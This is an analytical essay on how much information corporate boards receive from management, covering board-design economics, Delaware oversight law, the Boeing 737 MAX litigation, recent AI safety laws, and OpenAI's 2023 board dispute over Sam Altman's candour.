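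Other explanations do not depend on which advisers were consulted. The planners blamed the defeat on Kennedy's cancellation of a second air strike, but this cannot explain why he approved the landing. If he had called off the landing, he would have had to disband an armed and angry brigade and face the charge that he had abandoned a plan begun under his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower. Dulles and Bissell may also have assumed that Kennedy would send in American forces if the landing was about to fail, in which case a gloomy forecast would not have worried them much.

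The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that the advisers who did attend kept their doubts to themselves to preserve the group's unity. If Janis was right, inviting Amory would have helped only if Amory had been willing to disagree openly.

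## Can an overseer do better by asking for less?

A chief executive can respond to a demanding board by telling it less. If he does, shareholders may gain from directors who interfere less, because those directors may hear about more problems and be able to act on them. Economists have other arguments for restraint, some of which favour keeping a principal ignorant of things it could easily find out.

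### Why an executive might confide in a friendly board

Directors are supposed to both advise and monitor the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses how the two jobs interfere with each other. In its model, shareholders first decide how independent the board will be. The company then faces an unusual decision with many possible projects. The executive learns which group of projects is worth examining and chooses whether to tell the directors, who have time to investigate only one group. If they know where to look, they discover which project is best for shareholders and try to take over the decision. If they fail to take it over, the executive decides and they advise him.

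The executive wants good advice, but he prefers a slightly different project and enjoys being in control. Suppose that advice is worth 0.2 to him, that being overruled costs him 0.5, and that the directors cannot overrule him unless he shares his information. If they would then overrule him with probability $\pi$, he shares only when

$$0.2 - 0.5\pi \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \pi \le 0.4.$$

In the full model, uninformed directors sometimes overrule him too, so what matters is how much sharing raises the probability. Adams and Ferreira write his condition for sharing as

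$$(\sigma_M^2-\sigma_\varepsilon^2) + p(I)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 - p(I)\,b \ge 0.$$

The first term is his gain from advice, which reduces his uncertainty about the best project from $\sigma_M^2$ to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The middle term is there because he prefers the directors to be well informed if they are going to take over anyway. $p(I)$ is the increase in the probability that he is overruled, which grows with the board's independence $I$, and $b$ is the value he places on control.

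A chief executive who cares little about control tells even a fully independent board everything. If he cares more, shareholders may do best with a board just lenient enough for him to confide in. If he cares so much that he would confide only in a very weak board, shareholders may do best with a fully independent one that relies on what it learns by itself.

Suppose management knows that 10 of 100 routine model releases are dangerous, and the board would approve them all if it heard nothing. A board that overrules management 40 per cent of the time hears about all ten and stops four, while a board that would stop every dangerous release hears about none. The strict board therefore stops more of them only if an independent channel reveals more than 40 per cent of them.

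The strict directors could try to punish the executive for his silence. Adams and Ferreira assume that this does not work, because directors with limited time may not know what to ask for and cannot be sure that he has any information. The same uncertainty about whether information exists stopped the unravelling of hidden test results.

Directors can also be friendly in the sense that they share the executive's taste in projects. Such directors give him more precise advice because they have less reason to slant it, but they intervene less often, and when they do, they choose projects that are worse for shareholders.

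Many European companies have one board to advise the executive and another to supervise him. He can then talk freely to his advisers, provided that they do not pass on what he says. Adams and Ferreira found that shareholders prefer this arrangement when the executive values control highly. Otherwise, a single board is better because it can use what it learns as an adviser to monitor him.

### Which directors to choose

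*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) distinguishes directors who try to uncover what the chief executive knows from directors who look for facts he does not know. A company with a fixed number of board seats can add directors of one kind only by having fewer of the other.

The earlier budget example can illustrate their model. Let the right budget be the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. The executive knows the first, the advisory directors discover the second with probability $q$, and he wants to spend $20 million too much. Suppose the monitoring directors have failed to uncover what he knows. If the board keeps the decision, it has to rely on his vague report of the first amount, for an expected loss of 0.061. If it delegates, he overspends, for a loss of 0.040, and can use only a vague report from the board about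 the second amount, for a further expected loss of $0.061q$. Delegation is therefore better when

$$0.061 > 0.040 + 0.061q, \quad\text{so}\quad q < 0.34.$$

Replacing advisers with monitors lowers $q$ and makes the board more willing to delegate. An executive who wants to keep control may therefore prefer a board with more monitors than shareholders would choose, even though the monitors will watch him more closely. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that rules requiring closer monitoring can do harm where executives' interests differ most from shareholders'. They also warn that an executive may choose complicated projects because the board will struggle to decide on them without him. Shareholders can discourage this by appointing mostly advisers beforehand, which makes the board likely to keep the decision.

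Friendliness can be a mistake when the executive has little to tell. Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu explain why in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards*. A friendly board communicates better with the executive, while an aggressive one has more reason to gather information for itself. If he is well informed, shareholders do best with a board that is either neutral or friendly. If he is not, they do best with one that is neutral or antagonistic. The model also predicts less friendly boards where directors can get information cheaply. (The authors mention the brief removal of the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship.)

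Isaka (2016), in *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?*, compares a board that knows only what insiders know with one that also brings in outside information. Isaka found that shareholders generally do better with the informed board. The main exception is when that board can intervene so easily that executives avoid consulting it. An incompetent executive may still consult the less informed board, which can then correct him. Shareholders may also prefer the less informed board if directors enjoy taking decisions for their own sake, if disputes with the executive are very damaging, or if a company has so many unrelated businesses that it needs its board seats for people who know those businesses. Even then, the "uninformed" directors know what is going on inside the company, so the result does not support keeping a board ignorant of its own company's tests.

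The case for a friendly board therefore depends on the executive having valuable information that directors have no other good way to get. The case is weaker when the executive decides what to investigate as well as what to share, because Gregor and Michaeli found that unfriendly directors then receive better reports.

### Initiative, threats and conformity

A principal who knows less may get more work out of an agent, because the agent has less reason to search if he expects the principal to overrule him. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent learns the facts with probability $e$ and the principal learns them with probability $E$. If the agent's favourite project is worth $b$ to him, his expected gain from searching is $(1-E)eb$, which falls as $E$ rises.

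Suppose that, as a result, the agent succeeds with probability $1-E$. The table shows the principal's payoff, before subtracting its own effort, as a fraction of the value of its favourite project. Again, $\alpha$ measures how good the agent's favourite project is for the principal.

| Chance that the principal learns the facts | Chance that the agent does | Payoff if α = 0.9 | Payoff if α = 0.5 |
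|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When interests are closely aligned, occasional checking is worse than none, and the principal must learn the facts about 89 per cent of the time before checking improves on staying ignorant. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, more knowledge always helps. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal can encourage initiative by supervising so many people that it has little time to interfere with any of them, and that the best organisations are always overloaded in this sense. This argument is much weaker for a dangerous product, because the agent's favourite project may be one that the principal badly needs to stop.

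An overseer's ignorance can also make its threats more believable, as Crémer's argument about easier access to information implies. Suppose a board says it will replace the chief executive after any serious accident. His job is worth 1 to him, taking care lowers his payoff by 0.2, and care reduces the chance of an accident from 40 to 10 per cent. If he believes the board, care raises the expected value of his job by 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so he is careful. Now suppose an inquiry after an accident would show half the time that he is still the best person for the job, and the board would then keep him. Care is now worth only 0.15 to him, so he doesn't take it.

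A board that can bind itself to a rule can make such a threat without being ignorant. The argument also gives it no reason to avoid test results before a release, when it can still prevent the accident. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, showed that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can also give the agent a stronger incentive to reveal what he knows. Here too, ignorance is useful only because it changes the agent's behaviour.

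Experts who want to look competent may behave worse when a principal watches their decisions. Prat (2002), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its outcome. An expert whose actions are visible may ignore his own evidence and do what a competent expert would usually do. The principal then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell who is competent.

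Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and a reviewer decides which ones to send back for repair. Able reviewers always judge correctly. Weaker reviewers also catch every flaw, but they wrongly flag 80 per cent of sound models. If half of reviewers are able, 71 per cent of flagged models are flawed, so a reviewer should send back the models she flags. Able reviewers who do this send back 50 per cent of models, while weaker ones send back 90 per cent. If the board sees her decisions but never learns which models were flawed, sending back one model lowers its estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 to 36 per cent. A reviewer who worries about her job may therefore let every model through. If the board did not watch her individual decisions, she would have nothing to gain by ignoring her evidence.

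She would also be more willing to raise the alarm if the board later found out which models were flawed, since it would then know if she had ignored a real flaw. This fits Prat's general result that a principal has more reason to watch actions when it is more likely to see their consequences. Prat also found that the more a principal would gain by promising not to watch, the more it would later be tempted to break that promise.

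### Keeping the standard from the agent

A principal may want to conceal its own standards. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies experts, such as auditors, who can reject a proposal but cannot dictate its contents. In the opening example, an auditor knows the right value of an asset, which is between 1 and 9. The manager thinks every value in that range is equally likely and wants to report the highest one she will accept. She loses the square of the report's error if she accepts it and 1 if she refuses, so she accepts any report within 1 of the right value.

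If the overseer tells the manager the right value, he adds 1 to it. She accepts, but her loss is always 1, no better than if she had refused every report. If she says nothing, he reports 8, she refuses three-quarters of the time, and her expected loss is 0.83. If she tells him only whether the right value is between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5 or between 5 and 9, her loss falls to 0.58. Matsuno shows that her best policy is to divide the whole span into equal ranges. With five ranges, the manager always submits a report that she can accept, and her loss is about 0.25.

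The dilemma arises in any test that people can learn to pass. Matsuno gives the example of bank stress tests, in which regulators check whether banks could survive a crisis. If a regulator reveals exactly how it scores banks, they may improve their scores instead of their finances. Similarly, developers who knew the questions in a safety test could train their AI model on them. A board may therefore be right to keep some test questions secret, or to say roughly how much safety evidence it wants without naming an exact threshold.

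But such secrecy limits what the agent knows about the principal, and the auditor does better only because she knows the right value herself. Matsuno's analysis gives a board no reason to learn less about a model. It also suggests that a tougher auditor, one who finds it easier to refuse reports, may sometimes give the manager less information.

### Secrecy for security

Sometimes a principal limits its own information because an outsider might obtain it. Prat separates this reason from arguments about incentives. Voters may accept secrecy about national security so that hostile countries learn less, and shareholders may accept secrecy from a company to keep information from competitors. Both give up some control over the agent.

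An AI company has good reason to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who stole them could run the model. It may also want to restrict detailed results from tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But directors seldom need those details, since they can learn how much a model helped the testers without seeing the instructions it gave.

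When directors do need secret details, the company can tell fewer of them. Suppose each of ten directors has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, and a leak would cost the company 5. Telling all ten has an expected cost of about 0.48, which is more than the 0.4 that full information about a routine release is worth. Telling one has an expected cost of only 0.05, so the board gains 0.35 if it chooses a director whose advice the others can safely follow.

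Security restrictions can also protect an agent from criticism, whether or not anyone intends them to. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, secrecy excluded the CIA's own analysts, although they already worked with secret information. The sensitivity of a subject is not enough to justify excluding an adviser with suitable clearance.

### What boards do in practice

Directors usually meet in private, so researchers have to guess at much of what happens. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained complete minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes covered one year for each company between 2007 and 2009, a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They classified 2,459 items, 1,422 as decisions and 1,037 as updates.

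About 67 per cent of the items concerned supervision. Management presented more than one option in only 1 per cent of cases, and the directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 3 per cent. They asked for further information on 8 per cent of items and took some initiative on 8.1 per cent. Each meeting covered several items, so the share of meetings in which they asked for information, took initiative or voted against the chief executive was higher, at 63 per cent.

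These figures are consistent with management having most of the real authority, but they do not prove it. Directors may agree because they know too little to object, because the executive proposes only what they will accept, or because his proposals are good. The minutes also leave out conversations between meetings. Ministers appointed the directors, who had no direct financial stake in the company's success because they received a fixed fee of $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach nonetheless argue that the boards resembled those of other companies in size and composition, and that relations with the chief executive were probably similar too.

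The study did not test whether friendly directors hear more. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) comes closer. Companies with more independent directors tend to be more transparent, but this might be because transparent companies find it easier to attract such directors. The researchers therefore studied a change in regulation that forced some companies to make their boards much more independent. They found that information asymmetry (the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know) changed at the affected companies, and that management's disclosures also changed to some extent.

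Armstrong and colleagues conclude that companies can adjust their transparency to suit the board they have, which counts against the assumption that executives will simply tell independent directors less. But corporate transparency is only indirect evidence of what a chief executive tells directors in private, which is what Adams and Ferreira's model describes. A company could publish more and still keep a worrying test result from its board.

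### Where the harm falls on outsiders

In most of the board models, an arrangement counts as better if it benefits shareholders more. That is a poor standard for AI safety, because a dangerous AI model could harm many people who own no shares.

The earlier example had 10 dangerous models among 100 routine releases. The friendly board stops four of them and gives advice worth, say, 30 to the company over all 100 releases. Under a strict board, a rule requires the executive to disclose test results. He obeys in eight cases out of ten, so the board stops eight dangerous models, but he no longer asks it for advice.

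| Loss from each dangerous release | Benefit of the friendly board | Benefit of the strict board with compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 4, counting shareholders only | 46 | 32 |
| 99, counting everyone | 426 | 792 |

Shareholders would choose the friendly board, even though the public would be much better off with the strict one. The friendly board's advice would have to be worth more than 396 to make up for the four extra dangerous models it lets through. Shareholders may therefore sincerely prefer a board that is too lenient for everyone else.

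Compulsory disclosure also weakens the argument for friendly boards, because an executive who has to share a result cannot withhold it from directors he finds too strict. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that shareholders may benefit from more independent boards if disclosure also improves. They expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that makes executives certify their companies' accounts, to make friendly boards less useful by leaving directors better informed and more willing to intervene.

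Such a rule works best if it also requires certain tests before every release and gives the board a list of those completed. Otherwise management could get around it by running fewer tests.

But no rule can compel people to share every doubt. An engineer may suspect that a test is missing something without being able to prove it, and a chief executive may be unsure whether a release is wise. They are more likely to discuss such doubts with people who will not immediately use them to take over a decision, so friendly directors still have an advantage here. A company could keep some of that advantage by having one group of directors advise the executive while another receives the compulsory results and can stop a release. In Adams and Ferreira's model, an executive who values control tells the supervisors nothing voluntarily, so the second group would need direct access to the people who run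 the tests.

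## What must a company's board be told by law?

Company law rarely lists the reports that management must give directors. Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies, instead expects directors to set up some way of finding out what they need to know. Directors who breach this "duty of oversight" can owe the company damages, but only if they acted in bad faith. Newer rules for AI companies are more specific about what should reach the board, though some are voluntary.

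### How the duty of oversight developed

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. The modern duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. William Allen, the judge who reviewed a separate settlement with Caremark's stockholders, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for gathering information and reporting it to them.

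The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the stockholders' suit. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains that directors can be liable either if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

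Courts can hold directors liable both for ignoring warnings and for having no system to report problems to them. Directors would be safest hearing no warnings if they were liable only for ignoring them, and if they were liable only for lacking a system, they could set one up and leave its reports unread.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that some internal controls may not be enough. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, forced the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to recall all its products, and three customers died. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Management had given the directors some favourable information but had withheld important reports that were much less favourable. The court let the suit proceed, reasoning that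 food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

The ruling makes it risky for a board to let management alone decide what to report about a central danger. But it does not require an independent channel, since directors can meet the duty with a reporting system that management runs.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Stockholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for it.

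The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can take it over if they show that so many directors face a real risk of liability that the board cannot judge the matter fairly. They must support this with specific facts before they can question witnesses under oath. An accident does not prove that the directors failed to look for danger, and a poor reporting system does not prove that they never tried to build a good one.

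Directors have more freedom over ordinary business risks. In 2009, a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. Food safety is different because the law regulates it and a failure can kill customers. A court could treat AI safety like food safety, and the growing number of AI laws makes this more likely. But a danger that no law covers might still count as a business risk.

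### Boeing's missing channel

Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied these principles to the 737 MAX airliner. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was known to fail.

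Boeing's directors asked Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, to dismiss the stockholders' suit. At that stage, she had to accept the stockholders' specific allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. The facts below are therefore allegations that no court has tested at trial, though Boeing's own documents support many of them.

None of the five standing committees of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, none of them asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people at the meeting. They then gave the chief executive full authority over the final design, without requiring him to come back to them.

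Employees could report safety problems to an internal review body, but it had no link to the board. Some complaints reached senior management, but none reached the directors. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive and chairman from 2016, decided what to tell the board about the first crash and when. The directors had not requested any of the messages he sent in the following weeks.

| Period | What people below the board knew | What management told the board |
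|---|---|---|
| Before the first crash | MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it | Nothing about this, as far as the documents show |
| Summer 2018 | An engineer who managed work at the 737 MAX factory was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft | Nothing |
| November 2018 | Without a change to MCAS, the fleet would average a fatal crash every two or three years | The fleet was safe, and a report that Boeing had withheld information was false |
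| January and February 2019 | Airlines were still flying with the original software | A software "enhancement" would further improve safety |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that there would be a crash every two or three years, and Boeing's own analysis matched that estimate. The board first met about the initial crash more than three weeks later, in an optional telephone call. In February, two weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own.

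### What the judge decided

Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to continue on both grounds. She found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the directors had completely failed to set up a system for reporting on aircraft safety. The board had no committee responsible for safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require management to report on it. Management occasionally updated the board, but only with favourable news, and its own warnings did not reach the board. She added that boards did not have to meet every item on her list, because directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their company.

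The directors argued that they had followed the FAA's review of the aircraft. Zurn replied that meeting a regulator's requirements does not show that a board is monitoring safety. The directors had followed the review mainly to learn when they could start selling the aircraft.

The second ground was that the directors had ignored a warning. They could learn of the Lion Air crash without any internal channel, and newspapers soon reported that MCAS might have caused it. One director sent Muilenburg a news summary and expected him to brief the board, but the directors accepted his assurances without asking for evidence.

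Zurn also explained that directors with an effective reporting system may assume that all is well unless they receive a warning through it. In the earlier chain-of-command example, the absence of a warning could justify a novel release only if at least 62.5 per cent of bad news got through. The law sets no such threshold, so a board that makes an honest attempt to set up a reporting system can comply even if the system loses most warnings.

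Zurn relied partly on the directors' own words to show bad faith. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that he and Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, had sat on another company's board that began every meeting with product safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. The stockholders alleged that these statements were false.

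These statements suggest that the two men knew what good oversight involved. They are weaker evidence that most directors knew, before the first crash, that they were neglecting their duty. Even the stockholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, thought this part of the claim would be very difficult to prove. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), he described the directors' response to the first crash as the stronger part of the case.

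The stockholders got this evidence by using their right to inspect company records. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) stresses the importance of such requests for finding specific facts before a suit begins. Boeing handed over more than 44,100 documents, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if they lacked something helpful to the directors, it did not exist. This is the reasoning behind unravelling, and it works here because Boeing had every reason to produce helpful records. Directors who discuss safety but keep no minutes can therefore hurt their own case.

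In March 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. They can now usually get only formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. Private emails like Collins's would be harder to obtain, so a board with well-kept minutes may face less risk from what its members wrote to one another.

### What the settlement changed

The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. This was about 1 per cent of Boeing's $20 billion estimate of its costs from the crashes and the grounding, excluding litigation. The directors denied wrongdoing and paid nothing themselves. When some stockholders asked for an admission or a personal contribution, Zurn pointed out that no court had found the directors liable.

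Boeing also agreed to change how safety information reaches the board. Its chief aerospace safety officer must report to the full board at least twice a year. A safety committee of independent directors must receive employees' submissions to an internal complaints portal and important communications with the FAA. The company must keep the jobs of chief executive and chairman separate. Most of these measures bind Boeing for at least four years.

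These reports should make filtering harder because management can no longer decide whether to mention certain subjects, but most of the reports still pass through management. Boeing also created an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer. An employee with a complaint about that officer would need another route.

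The duty protects the company and its stockholders, as Zurn acknowledged, and passengers' families must seek compensation under other laws. Directors who worry only about oversight liability therefore have no direct reason to consider all the harm a dangerous product could do to outsiders.

### Officers who must pass warnings upwards

Boeing's stockholders also sued several of its officers (senior executives). Zurn dismissed that claim because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue the officers. She did not decide whether officers owe a duty of oversight.

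Another judge on the same court, Travis Laster, ruled in January 2023 that officers must try in good faith to gather information about their own areas and to report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. Stockholders of McDonald's had alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed colleagues himself. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while other officers' is usually their own department, though they might also have to report a sufficiently alarming sign elsewhere. Liability again requires bad faith. Laster was also ruling on allegations, not proven facts. He dismissed the separate claims against the directors in March.

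At an AI company, this duty would apply to a head of safety who learned that a model was dangerous. The duty would give her a legal reason to resist pressure to keep quiet, but it relies on the existing chain of command and does not create an independent channel. It also doesn't bind ordinary engineers, who may see the danger first.

The earlier chain of four people, each of whom passed on bad news 80 per cent of the time, shows the limits of the duty. If the two most senior people were officers and the duty made them perfectly reliable, bad news would reach the board 64 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. That is just high enough for silence to justify a novel release, but the board's expected payoff rises only from 0 to about 0.02.

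### California's anonymous reports

*California SB 53* (2025) is more specific about warnings from employees. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its internal reporting rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally demanding models.

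These companies must let employees who assess or manage AI risks report serious dangers anonymously. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the company must give whoever made the report a monthly update on its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This rule does not entitle officers or directors to receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

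The law gives employees a protected route to the board, but the company still runs that route. Management would break the law if it dropped a report, but directors might not notice without an independent way to count reports. Anonymity reduces the fear of retaliation that kept informants quiet in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's whistleblowing model. It may protect employees less in a small safety team, where the details of a failed test could reveal who complained.

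A quarterly schedule can also be too slow for a release decision. Suppose the engineers report every dangerous model four weeks before the board decides, but the company shares reports only once every 13 weeks. A report then has about a 31 per cent chance of reaching the directors in time. The board's expected payoff from a routine release is 0.62, compared with 0.50 if no report ever arrived and 0.90 if every report arrived at once. For a novel release the payoff stays at 0, because reporting is still too unreliable for the board to be reassured when it hears nothing. Nothing prevents a company from sharing urgent reports immediately.

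### Illinois's outside audits

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028.

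The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have access to all necessary materials, while respecting the company's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary of the law by the software supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days, and state officials also receive the report.

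This gives directors information that management does not write, since directors can at least read the published version. But the company chooses the auditor, and an annual report may arrive long after a particular release. The audit also measures compliance with rules the company wrote for itself. Suppose a framework allows management to use the persuasive test from the novel release example, which clears 37.5 per cent of dangerous models. An auditor could truthfully confirm that management had followed the framework, and the board would still gain nothing from the test. Directors who want more from an audit can question the auditor in private and ask for an assessment of the tests as well as of compliance.

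The Illinois law also strengthens internal reporting. Its duties towards whistleblowers go further than those in the similar California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Board responsibilities under the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but its provisions on these models do not specify what directors must be told. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

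Under that chapter, a company should divide responsibility for serious risks between several people and bodies. It can comply by making a committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how it manages these risks. A senior executive who does not also run research or product development then supports and monitors the risk management. Someone else provides assurance by checking whether the company's safety processes are adequate and reporting the findings to the overseers.

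The person who provides assurance can give the board an independent source of information if the board appoints and protects him, but management can influence what he says if he depends on the chief executive for his job and budget. The code expects outside assurance only where appropriate, so a company may rely largely on its own staff. Even so, a committee with this responsibility would have filled one of the clearest gaps at Boeing, where no committee was responsible for asking about safety.

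### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

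An external auditor gives directors a source of information independent of management only if the auditor can report to them without management's approval. A board committee that sees only papers written by the executives it oversees has no such source.

The accord could still matter in a later lawsuit. Stockholders bringing an oversight claim must show that directors knew what they were neglecting, and Zurn found evidence of such knowledge in Collins's and Calhoun's statements. If a company publicly promises a safety committee and an outside auditor but its directors knowingly set up neither, the directors will find it harder to argue that they did not realise the board needed them.

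## What did OpenAI's board not know before November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later the company decided to rehire him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Unlike Boeing's directors, who allegedly never asked for safety information, some of OpenAI's directors suspected that they were missing information, found people who would tell them more and acted on what they heard, but they still lost control of the company.

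Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding on 18 May and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), an antitrust part of the case was still unresolved.

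The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. The witnesses spoke under oath, but several had something at stake. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and two of the main witnesses against Altman have founded AI companies of their own.

### A board that relied on the people it oversaw

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board governed both and was responsible for making sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits humanity. The directors were therefore free to stop a profitable product for the public's sake, which ordinary shareholders might not want, but this freedom did not give them any information.

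By November 2023, the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. McCauley testified that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported. She added: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

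The outside directors had few chances to notice what management left out. In sworn pre-trial testimony in October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023 before the autumn, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so her testimony alone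 would carry less weight, but it is consistent with Toner's.

Altman has disputed Toner's account. At a conference in 2024, he said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Both accounts could be true if he described the plans in general terms without saying when ChatGPT would be released. Management may also have thought the launch too minor to mention, because developers could already try models from the same family.

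If Toner is right, management knew about the launch and did not tell the board. This counts as filtering even if management did not intend to deceive.

The outside directors could hardly have inferred from management's silence that a launch was coming. Toner said she was used to the board not being informed about things, and silence is informative only when management usually speaks up. Suppose a company launches a major product in one month out of ten. If management tells the board about 95 per cent of launches in advance, the chance of a launch in a month without notice is only 0.6 per cent. If it tells the board about just 20 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent, close to the original 10 per cent. The directors found out about ChatGPT once it was public, when they could no longer decide whether to release it.

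### The Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had failed to tell the board that he owned the fund, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*. Nobody disputes that he was the legal owner, but OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. OpenAI transferred control from Altman in 2024.

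This would also be filtering if Altman knew that the directors were unaware of his ownership and didn't tell them. A director could have checked who legally owned the fund by asking for its legal documents, without relying on anyone's description, but would first have had to know there was something to ask about. A company can reduce this problem by requiring executives to list every business they own or control, because leaving one out would then be a false statement.

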